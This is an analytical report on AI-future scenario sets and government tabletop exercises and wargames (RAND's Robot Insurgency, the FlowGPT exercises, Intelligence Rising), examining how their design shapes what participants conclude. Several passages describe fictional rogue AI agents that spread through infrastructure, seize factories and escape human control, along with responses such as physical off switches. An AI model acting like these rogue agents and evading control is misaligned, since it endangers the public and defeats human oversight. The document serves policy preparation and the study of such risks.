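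The department dropped both slow futures, which turned a fairly balanced set into one where AI always performs well. The reduced set may suit a study of how to cope with powerful AI, but it would be a poor way to judge a large purchase of AI for hospitals, because it leaves out Slow Burn, the future in which the purchase might disappoint. Suppliers of scenario sets should therefore ask users to record which scenarios they left out and why.

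### How the Centre for Future Generations and CIGI chose

The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels also used morphological analysis, but with more precise definitions. Its team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions and kept the nine that were most independent of one another. Each factor is either true or false, usually based on a threshold. For instance, AI research counts as automated if AI agents could make the whole process at least three times faster. A safety agreement counts only if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU.

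Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into roughly ten stories, and revised the stories with a panel of about 20 experts. The published set has five main scenarios, several of which split into different endings.

Yes-or-no thresholds make it easier to tell later whether a scenario is coming true. Few people could agree on whether global cooperation had reached a 2 or a 3, but they could count the signatories of a treaty. However, the team had to rule out in-between cases, and some of its exclusions look like strong political claims. For example, it rejected any future in which the United States and China race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a top security priority. The British team evidently found something close to that plausible,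 since the UK's Open Frontier scenario combines slow progress with high tension and a world split into US and Chinese camps.

The centre also left out futures where powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and wanted to keep the set small, not because it considered these futures unlikely. The UK set has the same gap, since its most open future scores only 2 for security. An official who read both sets could easily conclude that open models are always dangerous.

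Unlike the UK office, the centre kept people with direct industry ties off its panel, which reduces one conflict of interest but excludes people who know what is about to be released. The centre's first draft assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. After panel experts argued that states might settle into a long, cautious standoff, the team wrote both endings. It also revised the scenarios during eight months of drafting, adding an ending to its takeoff story after Chinese developers released competitive open models. These late changes kept the scenarios current but did not go through the structured expert review.

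CIGI used a simpler method for its Ottawa workshop, combining five rates of progress, two levels of controllability and three patterns of competition into 30 possibilities. It then picked five, mainly because they were extreme and neglected. They are AI Stall, Precarious Precipice, Hypercompetition, Hyperpower and Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability).

This is a reasonable way to choose scenarios for security officials, whose job is to consider neglected threats, but it causes problems when people later forget how the organisers chose them. CIGI urged governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including the possibility of human-level or superhuman AI within five years. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* reported that the exercise had concluded that governments must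 prepare now for such systems to arrive within five years, and left out the rest of the range. CIGI's overview also pairs each scenario with a recommended response, which for all three superintelligence scenarios is some form of international cooperation. That is fine in a report, but handing out the same table as a briefing would give players the answer before the discussion started.

The three sets agree on a good deal, including the importance of US–Chinese rivalry and the danger of losing control of AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the sets were not fully independent. CIGI supplied several of the experts who advised the Brussels centre, and at least two people advised both the centre and the UK office.

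### How many futures, and how likely

Most of these sets contain four or five scenarios. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) has four. The Centre for Future Generations thought that more than about ten would overwhelm readers, and a team that has to test a policy against every scenario in an afternoon will probably want fewer.

The Brussels centre, like the UK office, gives no probabilities. The office argues that calculating a number does not remove this kind of uncertainty, and the centre wanted readers to consider each path on its merits. Another reason to leave out probabilities is that an official who sees a 5 per cent chance of disaster may stop reading, even though that chance can justify a lot of preparation. CIGI makes that argument about AGI, using the same figure.

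Readers can still infer probabilities when a report leaves them out, for example by counting scenarios. Two of the five UK scenarios have slow progress, two have continued progress and one has a takeoff, so a reader might conclude that a takeoff has about a one-in-five chance. Three of CIGI's five involve superintelligence, which would suggest a 60 per cent chance. Neither team intended these proportions as probabilities. Vivid detail may also raise readers' estimates, since imagining an event can make it seem likelier.

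Readers may treat the middle trajectory as the forecast, so its label matters. The office calls it a continuation of current trends, and has AI completing tasks that would take a person a month or longer by about 2029 or 2030. But the METR estimates it cites, of the length of software tasks AI can complete, doubled roughly every three months until February 2026, when they reached 12 hours. At that rate, AI would reach tasks of a working month (about 160 hours) in early 2027. Even at the slower rate the office also cites, a doubling every seven months, it would do so in spring 2028. The office has grounds for caution, because METR's estimates cover only software tasks and require AI to succeed only half the time, and progress on messier work may be slower. Still, the middle trajectory is slower than the recent trend in software, so a department that planned around it would be assuming a partial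 slowdown.

I would not put probabilities in the narratives themselves.

Officials deciding how much to spend need some sense of likelihood, but organisers can supply it in a separate note that shows how far forecasters disagree. In 2023, the experts the UK office consulted gave dates for AGI that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Giving this range is more honest than putting a single percentage beside each scenario. The briefing should also state that the number of scenarios of each kind does not indicate how likely that kind is.

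### Names, gains and losses

People remember a scenario's name after they forget its contents. CIGI's names are alarming, and some of the UK's 2023 names, such as "Wild West" and "Knife's Edge", were too. "AI Disappoints" was slanted the other way, since slow progress would disappoint only people who wanted fast progress.

The 2026 names are calmer, but two of them now make their futures sound better than they are. Take-Off sounds like good news for an economy, but in that future an AI system nobody can control runs critical infrastructure. In Transformation Economy, unemployment is at recession levels. Duller names that describe the main scores, such as "fast progress, weak control", would be fairer. Organisers who want memorable names could let participants choose them after reading the scenarios.

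Charts can also be slanted. The office draws each scenario's six scores as a shape on a radar chart, where a bigger shape looks like a better result, even though a high score is good for security and bad for labour displacement. A plain table avoids this problem. The written description of the Slow Burn chart also calls it "weak" in displacement, which makes keeping people in work sound like a failing.

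Every UK scenario contains both gains and losses. Take-Off has new medicines and rapid growth, while workers in Augmented Growth lose skills and struggle when their AI systems fail. But readers may not weigh gains and losses equally, even when both get equal space. When the office tested the 2023 scenarios on members of the public, in a small and hurried study, participants found the risks easy to imagine and the opportunities harder to grasp. Officials may react differently, and a defence planner may easily grasp a military opportunity. Writers can help by making both sides equally concrete, for example by describing one patient cured by a new drug as well as one worker who loses a job.

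### Where military advantage and restraint appear

All five UK scenarios mention defence, which is better than confining the subject to the most frightening one. AI is central to drone warfare in Slow Burn, cuts the time needed to select targets from hours to seconds in Open Frontier, and leaves many countries dependent on foreign systems for their defence in Transformation Economy.

Decisive military advantage appears only in Take-Off, where even a small lead could leave an adversary "blind and defenceless". Agreed international limits on military AI appear only in Augmented Growth, where AI is less capable and the economy is booming. An officer who expects a takeoff will therefore find a race in that scenario but no example of countries agreeing to limits. Take-Off does contain a strong warning, since the leading country does not control its own AI. But an officer who trusts their own side's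 engineers to do better can dismiss that warning and still see a reason to race.

The 2023 set was slightly better here. Two of its futures had the most capable AI, one scoring 1 for safety and the other 4. The office merged them because both were partly about AI escaping control, and it considered the score of 4 misleading. The score may have been misleading for that story, but the merger left no future in which AI is both extremely capable and reasonably secure.

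The cooperation scale has a similar gap. In 2023, its top end meant shared resources, aligned regulation and less conflict. In 2026, even a score of 5 means that states continue to militarise AI. The office may be right that nothing better is plausible by 2030, but this is a political judgement, and it prevents officials from examining a future with much less military AI.

The simplest fix is to pair Take-Off with a second scenario that has the same AI capability but better security and more cooperation. The office's own evidence supports this, since it includes the possibility that very capable AI could push states to cooperate as well as to race. The second scenario would need real drawbacks, such as slower access to new medicines and a constant fear that a rival is cheating. The Brussels centre did something similar when it gave its arms race and diplomacy scenarios two endings each, so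 that neither policy always works or always fails. An organiser short of time could write the second scenario as a single page and have half the group read it instead of Take-Off.

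## Running a short crisis exercise for senior officials

Short crisis exercises let senior officials practise responding to a single crisis with little time to think, whereas a department can spend weeks testing a policy against several futures. Demand for these exercises seems to be growing. According to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026), Japan's finance minister said in October that the G7 intends to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, though officials have not announced a date.

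RAND has described its "Day After AGI" exercise in enough detail for other organisers to copy it. A session takes two hours and participants do not have to prepare, so RAND can repeat each scenario with many groups.

### RAND's procedure

In the version for security officials, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, in which cabinet members and other senior officials agree on advice for the President. Smith and colleagues describe these steps:

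1. The organisers recruit ten to 16 people. They choose a date only when they are confident of getting at least ten, with a range of professional backgrounds.
2. Each player takes a committee member's role. The role-play is light: players represent their department's interests without having to follow its line or imitate anyone who has held the post. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting.
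3. The organisers set the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that technology, politics and the country's weak points are much the same as today, apart from any changes in the briefing.
4. In turn one, an expert presents intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and answers questions.
5. The facilitator leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, what it could do and what might follow. Players consider courses of action from their fictional staffs and recommend a way forward to the President.
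6. In turn two, the expert reports a new development, which usually makes the crisis worse but is sometimes just unexpected. The group then discusses what to do now.
7. The facilitator asks players to look back and reassess their first choices.
8. Some groups also backcast, in this case from the crisis to what the government could have done to prevent it or limit the damage.

A note-taker records the issues players struggled with, the capabilities they lacked and the playbooks they wanted. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare notes from several runs and write an after-action report, the organisers' account of what participants said, decided and asked for. Because the note-takers also list capabilities that players only implied they needed, an item in the report may be either a player's request or an analyst's interpretation. Other organisers would do well to label each item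 accordingly.

If the briefings, questions and look back take up half an hour of a two-hour exercise, 16 players have less than six minutes each to speak. A group can discover a disagreement in the remaining 90 minutes but will rarely resolve it.

Setting the crisis in the near future means players don't have to imagine new institutions, and makes the threat harder to dismiss. It can also favour the attacker if the writers give the attacker much better AI but leave the country's defences as they are today. Real defenders would have better AI by then too. At the pace METR measured up to February 2026, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double four to six times in 12 to 18 months. The expert should therefore tell players what AI their own side has.

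### The nuclear exercises behind the format

RAND developed the method in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises for the US Air Force, with more than 200 participants. Groups of six to 12 acted as the President's advisers and wrote the President a memo at each of three steps. They began with the Day Of, when a nuclear crisis broke out, then moved to the Day After, when someone had used nuclear weapons. They finished with the Day Before, set months or years earlier, and considered how to make such a crisis less likely or less damaging.

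The researchers rejected a two-sided game, in which a second group would have played a new nuclear power, because each game might have taken a different course, making the groups' answers hard to compare. Running such games would also have distracted the team from observing the players. They rejected a questionnaire too, partly because percentages would have looked more precise than they were.

These are still good reasons for using one committee and a fixed script. But in the AGI exercises, the Day Before has become optional, even though it is the only step about decisions officials can take now. In the nuclear exercises, many participants concluded that the United States should concentrate on preventing such crises from becoming possible, even though the scenarios were mostly about responding to them. An organiser who is short of time should shorten turn two before dropping the Day Before.

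### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran its cyberattack scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In turn one, a deadly cyberattack in Los Angeles has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. Similar attacks have occurred around the world. The US government does not know who is responsible, and much depends on the answer. It is considering military action against suspected states, and also shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents, so a rogue AI is among the suspects from the start.

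Turn two takes place a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to rogue AI agents. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Part played by China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move first to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
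| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks fast, before the AI spreads | Essential partner |

A wrong guess could therefore do great harm. If a government mobilised against China and then learned that a rogue AI was responsible, it would have antagonised the country whose help it most needed.

Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening cyber defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. This list may be the most useful result of the four sessions for a ministry, because it does not depend on the ending the writers chose.

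An exercise that names the attacker at the outset cannot produce this kind of list. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a tabletop exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, where members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks. This is a sensible way to rehearse a conflict with China, but politicians who attended only exercises of this kind would get no practice at asking whether China was responsible.

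Robot Insurgency players said they would be more likely to respond aggressively, and to take preventive steps that were themselves disruptive, if they did not know whether more attacks were coming. An organiser who adds a line about possible further attacks to the briefing may therefore make a group more willing to use force, even if the attack it has already suffered stays the same.

Nobody in these sessions played China, so when players in all four runs said in turn two that cooperation with China would be vital, no one was there to refuse, set conditions or suspect a trick. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation, also about a possible loss of control over AI, in which some participants played China and others played US agencies. A RAND-style session is too short for a second team, but the expert who gives the briefing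 could answer for foreign governments.

### What the players asked for

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but doubted the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. They pointed out that companies would have to cooperate, including foreign ones, because many robots are imported. Some thought off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, in case an attacker had taken over the software.

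Two groups that backcast this idea raised concerns about security and civil rights, and doubted whether the government could work with so many manufacturers. Backcasting made players examine their own request, which is a good argument for using it.

Their other requests were varied:

- They wanted the government to be able to capture and study a hostile AI quickly, trace its owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many noted that the necessary experts mostly work for private companies.
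- They wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, and to attack the rogue AI itself. Ideas for the second ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.
- They wanted backups for essential systems such as finance, food and health care.
- They wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance so that both sides would be familiar with the threat.
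- They wanted rules for using force against an AI, and plans for working quickly with other countries.
- At least some players in every run wanted a plan for continuing AI research during a cyberattack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI.

Two groups also discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck systems the government needed to end the crisis.

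### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The three European exercises used the same two-turn method but examined what a government should do about a dangerous AI it has paid for. Shamir and colleagues published their findings in July 2026. Their scenario drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer as a national champion. Officials who act against the company must admit that the government supervised it badly, and accept the political and economic consequences of damaging a strategic asset. They also have no reliable way to test the model themselves.

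In turn two, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is just as capable and has few safeguards. The government can pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it has no similar way to control a model that anyone can download.

Including a state-backed developer is clever because a minister who is enthusiastic about a national AI industry has to consider, within the same two hours, how that support could make it harder to act. Turn two escalates the crisis and also tests the measures that players proposed in turn one. Restricting access to FlowGPT does little once criminals can switch to its rival, whereas better protection for hospitals and power stations helps against both.

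Participants discussed how to protect critical systems, including by simulating attacks on them. They debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They also saw the crisis as a chance to build lasting institutions while attention and money were available. Planning for this is reasonable, but a facilitator should also ask which emergency measures should end when the emergency does.

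Six priorities emerged from the three sessions:

- Governments should agree in advance on what turns an AI incident into a national crisis.
- National agencies should review how exposed infrastructure and government systems are to AI-enabled attacks, so that they know what to protect first.
- Governments need their own technical experts to assess AI risks.
- Crisis messages should give specific, practical information to those most exposed. Participants found this more useful than broad warnings or silence.
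- Countries need arrangements for international cooperation that they can activate quickly, since negotiations in the exercise were too slow.
- Developers should share information with governments in an agreed form. Public funding and government contracts would give officials leverage to insist on it.

Most of these would help with either model. The last depends on the developer wanting public money, so it would do much less about the open-weight rival. Independent testing might even be easier with the rival, because the government could download it.

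The call for independent testing needs to be treated with some caution as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped develop the exercises, tests AI models itself, and the players faced a crisis in which no such testing was available, so they were almost certain to notice the gap. A government can find out whether it has the same gap outside the exercise, by checking whether it has people who could test a leading model at short notice.

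### The organisers choose the crisis

Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control in Robot Insurgency because people often describe the potential harm as very large. That is a good reason to rehearse the problem, but the sessions provide no evidence of how likely or serious loss of control is.

The severity of turn two also affects the lessons players draw. Many Robot Insurgency players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far, and Smith and colleagues report that players therefore stressed building capabilities before a crisis. The reasoning makes sense, but the scenario's writers had decided how far the agents spread. If the agents had reached only a few data centres, players might have put more effort into the response and less into preparation.

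A similar problem affects the look back. A player who urged action against China in turn one, then learns in turn two that China was not responsible, will probably remember that caution matters. If the writers had made China the culprit, the same player might have left convinced that speed matters. Organisers can reduce this effect by writing two versions of turn two, tossing a coin in front of the group to choose one, and describing the other at the end. A one-page alternative would take a few minutes.

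Participants' opinions have shifted during earlier RAND exercises of this type. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a Day After exercise on cyberattacks during a conflict between Iran and a US-led coalition. RAND ran it six times for the Pentagon between January and June 1995, with more than 170 participants in total. The team observed that, in almost every case, participants came to see the threat as more serious.

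The researchers' own view had changed in the same way as they spent longer on the subject and saw more hard problems without good solutions. So participants may simply have been learning. But the designers had also deliberately put the most severe threats they had found into one short crisis. We cannot tell from their observations how much of the change came from better understanding and how much from an unusually frightening story.

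For the same exercise, the Pentagon had asked RAND to concentrate on defence and, as far as possible, avoid US offensive capabilities. Molander and colleagues found it difficult to stop participants from thinking about them, partly because people who see an enemy use a weapon imagine using it themselves. The designers acknowledged offensive decisions in the crisis turns but left them out of the final discussion of near-term policy. An AI exercise about a hostile cyberattack is likely to prompt the same thoughts. If a facilitator bans the subject, players may leave with an attractive idea that nobody has challenged, so it is probably better to allow some time for it and ask what could go wrong.

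### Asking about gaps produces requests

Two of the three research questions behind RAND's AGI exercises are about missing capabilities and missing playbooks, so the exercises can be expected to produce a long list of requests. The pandemic sessions that Shenk and colleagues ran also produced one, with better biological surveillance and early warning at the top.

RAND has long used crisis games to find out what a government needs. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) drew on games whose aims included working out military requirements. Such games are good at revealing unnoticed gaps, because players try to do something and find that they cannot. But players don't have to pay for the capabilities they ask for, and none of RAND's three questions covers what the government already does well enough, what it could stop doing, or what else the money could buy.

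The requests that come out of an exercise are not necessarily for more AI. Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five playbooks from the Robot Insurgency sessions, and only the plan for continuing AI research is directly about developing more AI. The list also includes channels for cooperating with China and other countries. An agency that wants a larger budget could still quote only the items that suit it.

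After the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, one participant, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the events in it and that a comprehensive one seemed impossible to write. If he is right, officials may gain more from practising decisions without a plan than from commissioning a plan for each scenario.

Organisers can make requests more informative by requiring trade-offs. For example, they could give the group a fixed budget to divide among its requests, or ask players to name an existing programme they would cut. They could also ask which request would have changed the outcome of turn two, and which existing capability was good enough.

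RAND has proposed a stronger test for future runs. Players may start with the ability to trace the attack quickly, or the scenario may assume that the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If groups that know who attacked them still cannot agree on a response, attribution was not the main obstacle. RAND may also give players finished playbooks to criticise, which should show whether a plan that sounded useful in one session helps in the next.

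The number of groups that make a request is a poor guide to its importance. Millot and colleagues did not claim that their findings were statistically relevant, even though they had far more participants than Robot Insurgency. All four Robot Insurgency groups proposed responses that required close coordination with companies, other governments and civil society, but only one pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed. A ministry that ranked requests by how often they came up would put secure communications near the bottom, although much of the plan depends on them.

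## Running a multi-team game about an AI race

A multi-team game adds the live opponents that RAND's crisis sessions lack. Senior US officials have tried this. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, began a planning process in 2022 in which officials tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves towards AGI, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Part of the process, Sullivan said, was "playing them against each other" under different circumstances. The details are classified, and the fullest public record of such a game comes from Intelligence Rising.

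In any such game, someone has to decide what happens when two teams' moves conflict. Wargamers call this adjudication. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator adjudicates, and so has to know something about AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

A standard game takes about four hours, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where much of the game was designed. Of the four teams, two play the US and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, usually one from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years and a game often spans 10 to 14 years, so players get five to seven turns of well under an hour each.

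Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe what happens in a turn:

1. Teams negotiate with one another, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players are able to describe. The limit of two forces them to decide what deserves their attention.
3. Each team divides its AI research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which earlier ones. One lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings.
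4. All teams commit before they know what the others have chosen, and they may keep their actions or their research secret. The facilitator then resolves everything at once and tells each team what it would know.

The facilitator decides whether an action works using dice and each team's four scores: soft power (influence), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget. A separate score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10. New AI products bring "concerns", such as disinformation, which lower stability if nobody deals with them. The US team faces an election every second turn, which the facilitator settles with a die roll adjusted for circumstances such as unemployment.

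The top level of the tree is "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to determine whether it is safe. Each team has its own victory conditions, and under some conditions everybody loses.

### An invented turn

The designers have not published a full rulebook, so the numbers and dice rules in this example are invented, except that a team rolls one die for each unit of research "talent" it puts into a project. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes that rule in an early version of the game. Suppose a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six, and it is turn three, with stability at 6.

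| Team | Policy actions | Research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Block chip exports to China; offer Alphabet a contract in return for safety audits | 2 dice on safety |
| China | Propose a safety treaty; hack Alphabet (secret) | 2 dice on safety |
| Alphabet | Recruit researchers abroad; lobby against audits | 4 dice on the next language level (secret), 1 on safety |
| Tencent | Stockpile chips; fund university scholarships | 3 dice on the next language level |

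Alphabet has a 52 per cent chance of its breakthrough and rolls a six. Tencent has a 42 per cent chance and fails. The US safety project succeeds and the other two fail.

For the hack, each side rolls a die and adds its cyber power, and the attacker needs the higher total. China has 4 points and Alphabet has 3, which gives China a 58 per cent chance. China rolls a five and Alphabet rolls a four, so China wins 9 to 7.

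The facilitator now has to decide whether the hackers got in before or after Alphabet's breakthrough, which dice cannot settle. If it was after, China has the breakthrough too and the race is level; otherwise, they stole old research and the American side is ahead. The facilitator decides on "after", lowers stability to 5 for the chip ban and then to 4 for a neglected concern, and announces only the public news. The US team likes the idea of a treaty but has already used both of its actions, so it cannot formally respond for another two years.

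### How the facilitators studied 43 games

Three facilitators (Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher) ran the 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game describing its main events, but did so for only 17. They also had reports to clients for about a quarter of the games. For the rest they relied on memory, in some cases going back nearly four years.

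Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The facilitators separately answered three questions about messages for policymakers, recurring events, and how their own views had changed. They then met to group the answers, and found twelve groups of recurring events.

This was a sensible way to organise impressions, but it could not produce counts, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly write "often" or "in a few games". The facilitators had been comparing notes for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The forms had also asked them to rate eleven themes, including espionage, agreements and competition for talent, so it isn't surprising that similar themes appeared among the twelve clusters.

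The study acknowledges most of these weaknesses. It notes that the facilitators are similar in age, gender and university background, that each made rulings slightly differently, and that new facilitators came from the existing ones' professional networks. The study also leaves out games that use a "policy tree" of ways to govern AI, which the designers added in 2023, so a sponsor who books the game today may get a version with more policy detail than the study describes.

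### What kept happening

Most of the recurring events have an obvious connection to a rule.

| Recurring event | How often | Rule or ruling that makes it likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race to advance AI | Almost always, if research is public | Every team has research capacity to use each turn |
| Teams steal AI secrets | Among the most common events in all games | Teams have cyber power and can act in secret |
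| States and companies form national blocs | Typical | The teams come in national pairs |
| Global stability falls | Nearly always, for instance to 2 or 3 by turn four | New products create concerns by default |
| Governments act late | Most games | A government has two actions every two years |
| Several teams reach the top level in the last turn | Often | Breakthroughs become public, or the facilitator introduces them |
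| Somebody breaks a treaty to slow or share AI | Usual in the few games with such a treaty | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will cheat |

The link between the game's design and its findings is closest for the finding that governments are too slow. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. They then report, as an insight for policymakers, that governments fail to keep up. Real governments may well be too slow, but the game gives the US team only two actions per turn, while a real government has thousands of officials working on different problems at once.

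Some patterns depend on the facilitators' rulings. Players found it easier to nationalise AI companies in China than in the United States, and the facilitators thought this gave China an advantage. But the facilitators had made the US team pass extra checks, representing Congress or the courts, before it could take over a company. That rule reflects a reasonable view of American politics, though it built the difference into the game.

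Other patterns depend on the players. The facilitators found that China usually behaved more predictably than the United States and took safety at least as seriously, but most players were American or European, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The facilitators also found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to end badly for the world. They acknowledged that this depended on how players portrayed the new president, and that even US citizens struggled to switch between the parties. An organiser who repeated that finding to officials in a Republican administration would probably lose their trust, with some justification given these caveats.

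Taiwan came up often, and in about a third of the most recent games China invaded the island to take its chip factories. The invasions slowed AI development without stopping it and increased mistrust. In a few games, somebody used nuclear weapons.

In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator explicitly offered it the choice of waiting because the AI might be unsafe. No team ever waited, even though many of these players knew about AI risks before they arrived and some had spent the game, in character, lecturing others about safety.

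Even here the format probably contributed. Players who know the session is nearly over have little reason to wait, since they won't win by waiting and won't suffer from a catastrophe. The format probably also contributed to another recurring event, in which the losing bloc attacks the leader just before the leader deploys. These attacks made the facilitators significantly more worried about a real war over AI. Unlike the players, a government that launched one would have to live with the consequences. Organisers can test how much this matters by not announcing which turn is the last, or by playing one more turn after deployment.

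### What came before the better endings

The games that ended well usually involved cooperation between states. Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns, and signed agreements with strict checks on both governments and companies. The facilitators came to think it especially important that each side promise to leave the other's system of government alone if it got the most advanced AI first. Without that promise, the side that was behind could see its rival's deployment as a threat to its survival.

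Pausing before the top level of the tree also helped, because it left time to check that the AI was safe, though the facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic. Players sometimes agreed to stop before building the most powerful AI, but no team ever delayed deployment once it had built one. If real developers behave similarly, a policy that relies on a last-minute decision to wait is weaker than one that applies earlier.

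Neither a team that championed safety nor a treaty guaranteed a good ending. Even when every party honoured an agreement to go slowly, the facilitator usually still rolled a die to decide the outcome.

These findings don't show whether cooperation makes AI safer, because the facilitators decided how safe an advanced system was. If they believed it does, they would have given cooperating teams better odds of a safe system. The games are more useful for learning what makes cooperation difficult for players, such as a treaty without inspections, or talks that begin only when one side is about to win.

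### What the race rules build in

Avin and colleagues explain that they made research talent scarce partly because it "generates an adversarial tension", which pushes players to find more creative solutions. In their view, a game without opponents rarely produces the surprising scenarios that make it worth playing. That's a good reason to build rivalry into a game, but it limits what anyone can conclude from players acting as rivals.

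Teams can put their research into safety and sign treaties instead of racing, but racing is the default. A team that wants to stop advancing has to leave points unused or persuade its rivals to stop too. Even then, the facilitator can announce that an outside laboratory has made the next breakthrough. States can also win by accumulating soft, hard or cyber power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the game is "implicitly zero sum", so one team's gain tends to be another's loss.

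A race in such a game is weak evidence about real states, because the rules can make players race whether or not real states are bound to. Suppose, using made-up figures, that players would race in 95 per cent of games if real states are bound to race, and in 90 per cent if they are not. Someone who began with a 50 per cent belief that states are bound to race, and then watched the teams race in one game, should raise it only to about 51 per cent. Watching 43 games would help less than it seems to, because they all share the same rules.

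The first of two serious replies is that the designers did not invent the rivalry. President Trump has called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance in technology, and AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get ahead. I think this reply is right, and it is a good defence of the rules as realistic. But then the evidence for a race is what governments and companies are doing, and the game adds little to it.

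The other reply is that role-play has a record of predicting real decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices were bad at forecasting the outcome of a conflict when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles did much better. But the participants in that research were given a conflict and had to work out what the parties would decide. The findings therefore support using a game to study how an AI race might end, but are much weaker evidence that a game can predict whether a race will happen.

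A lasting treaty would be stronger evidence than a race, because the rules work against it. Organisers should still take into account who played, since a group drawn largely from people worried about AI is more likely than most to want a treaty.

Organizers can test directly how much the rules matter by changing one and playing again. Some groups could start with an inspection treaty already in force, or with a victory condition that all four teams can meet together. If those groups also race, organizers can't attribute the result to the starting position. The officials in Sullivan's planning process may have done something like this.

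The choice of four teams also assumes that other actors matter little. In the early, less structured games, the designers tried other roles and found that players without advanced AI research or direct power over it had few options and little effect, so they thought adding more players might not change much. But the facilitator decided how much effect those players had, and the game has since missed at least one important group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups, which appear only as outside shocks, developed many of the leading products. British or German officials may also question whether the game is worth four hours of their time, since their governments have no team in it.

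### A faster pace than the designers expected

When the designers built the structured version in 2019, they made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts. They wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be faster than the players had expected. They also wanted world politics in the game to stay familiar, which is easier if AI arrives sooner. They did not intend to convince anyone that the pace was accurate, but later found, "to our chagrin", that it had been closer to reality than their forecasts.

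The result doesn't settle whether this was fair to the players. The designers chose the pace for its effect on people's beliefs, when they thought it was probably too fast, and they would have made the same choice if AI had then stalled. They also judge its accuracy themselves, and have not published a year-by-year comparison of the technology tree with real events.

On the other hand, their median forecasts would not have been a neutral choice either. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to a forecasting tournament in 2022 in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI on every capability measure due to be checked by 2024 or 2025. A game built on that consensus would have taught officials to expect too little. The costs of the two errors differ as well, since a government that prepares too early wastes some money, while one that prepares too late may not get another chance.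 (A government that rushes into building AI because it overestimates a rival could do more harm than waste money.)

I think the choice was fair for a teaching game, provided the facilitator told players about it. The facilitator could have said, "AI improves faster in this game than we expect, because we want you to practise for that possibility." Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say whether players were told. Players who weren't told would reasonably take the pace as the experts' best guess, especially in a game that, according to CSER, is meant partly to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible".

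A single fast pace is harder to defend when the game is meant to explore policy. Faster progress brings governments more problems in each two-year turn, but they still have only two actions, so they look less competent. It also leaves fewer turns for treaties to build trust before AGI arrives. An organiser could run a second group with AI advancing at half the speed and see which conclusions hold at both speeds.

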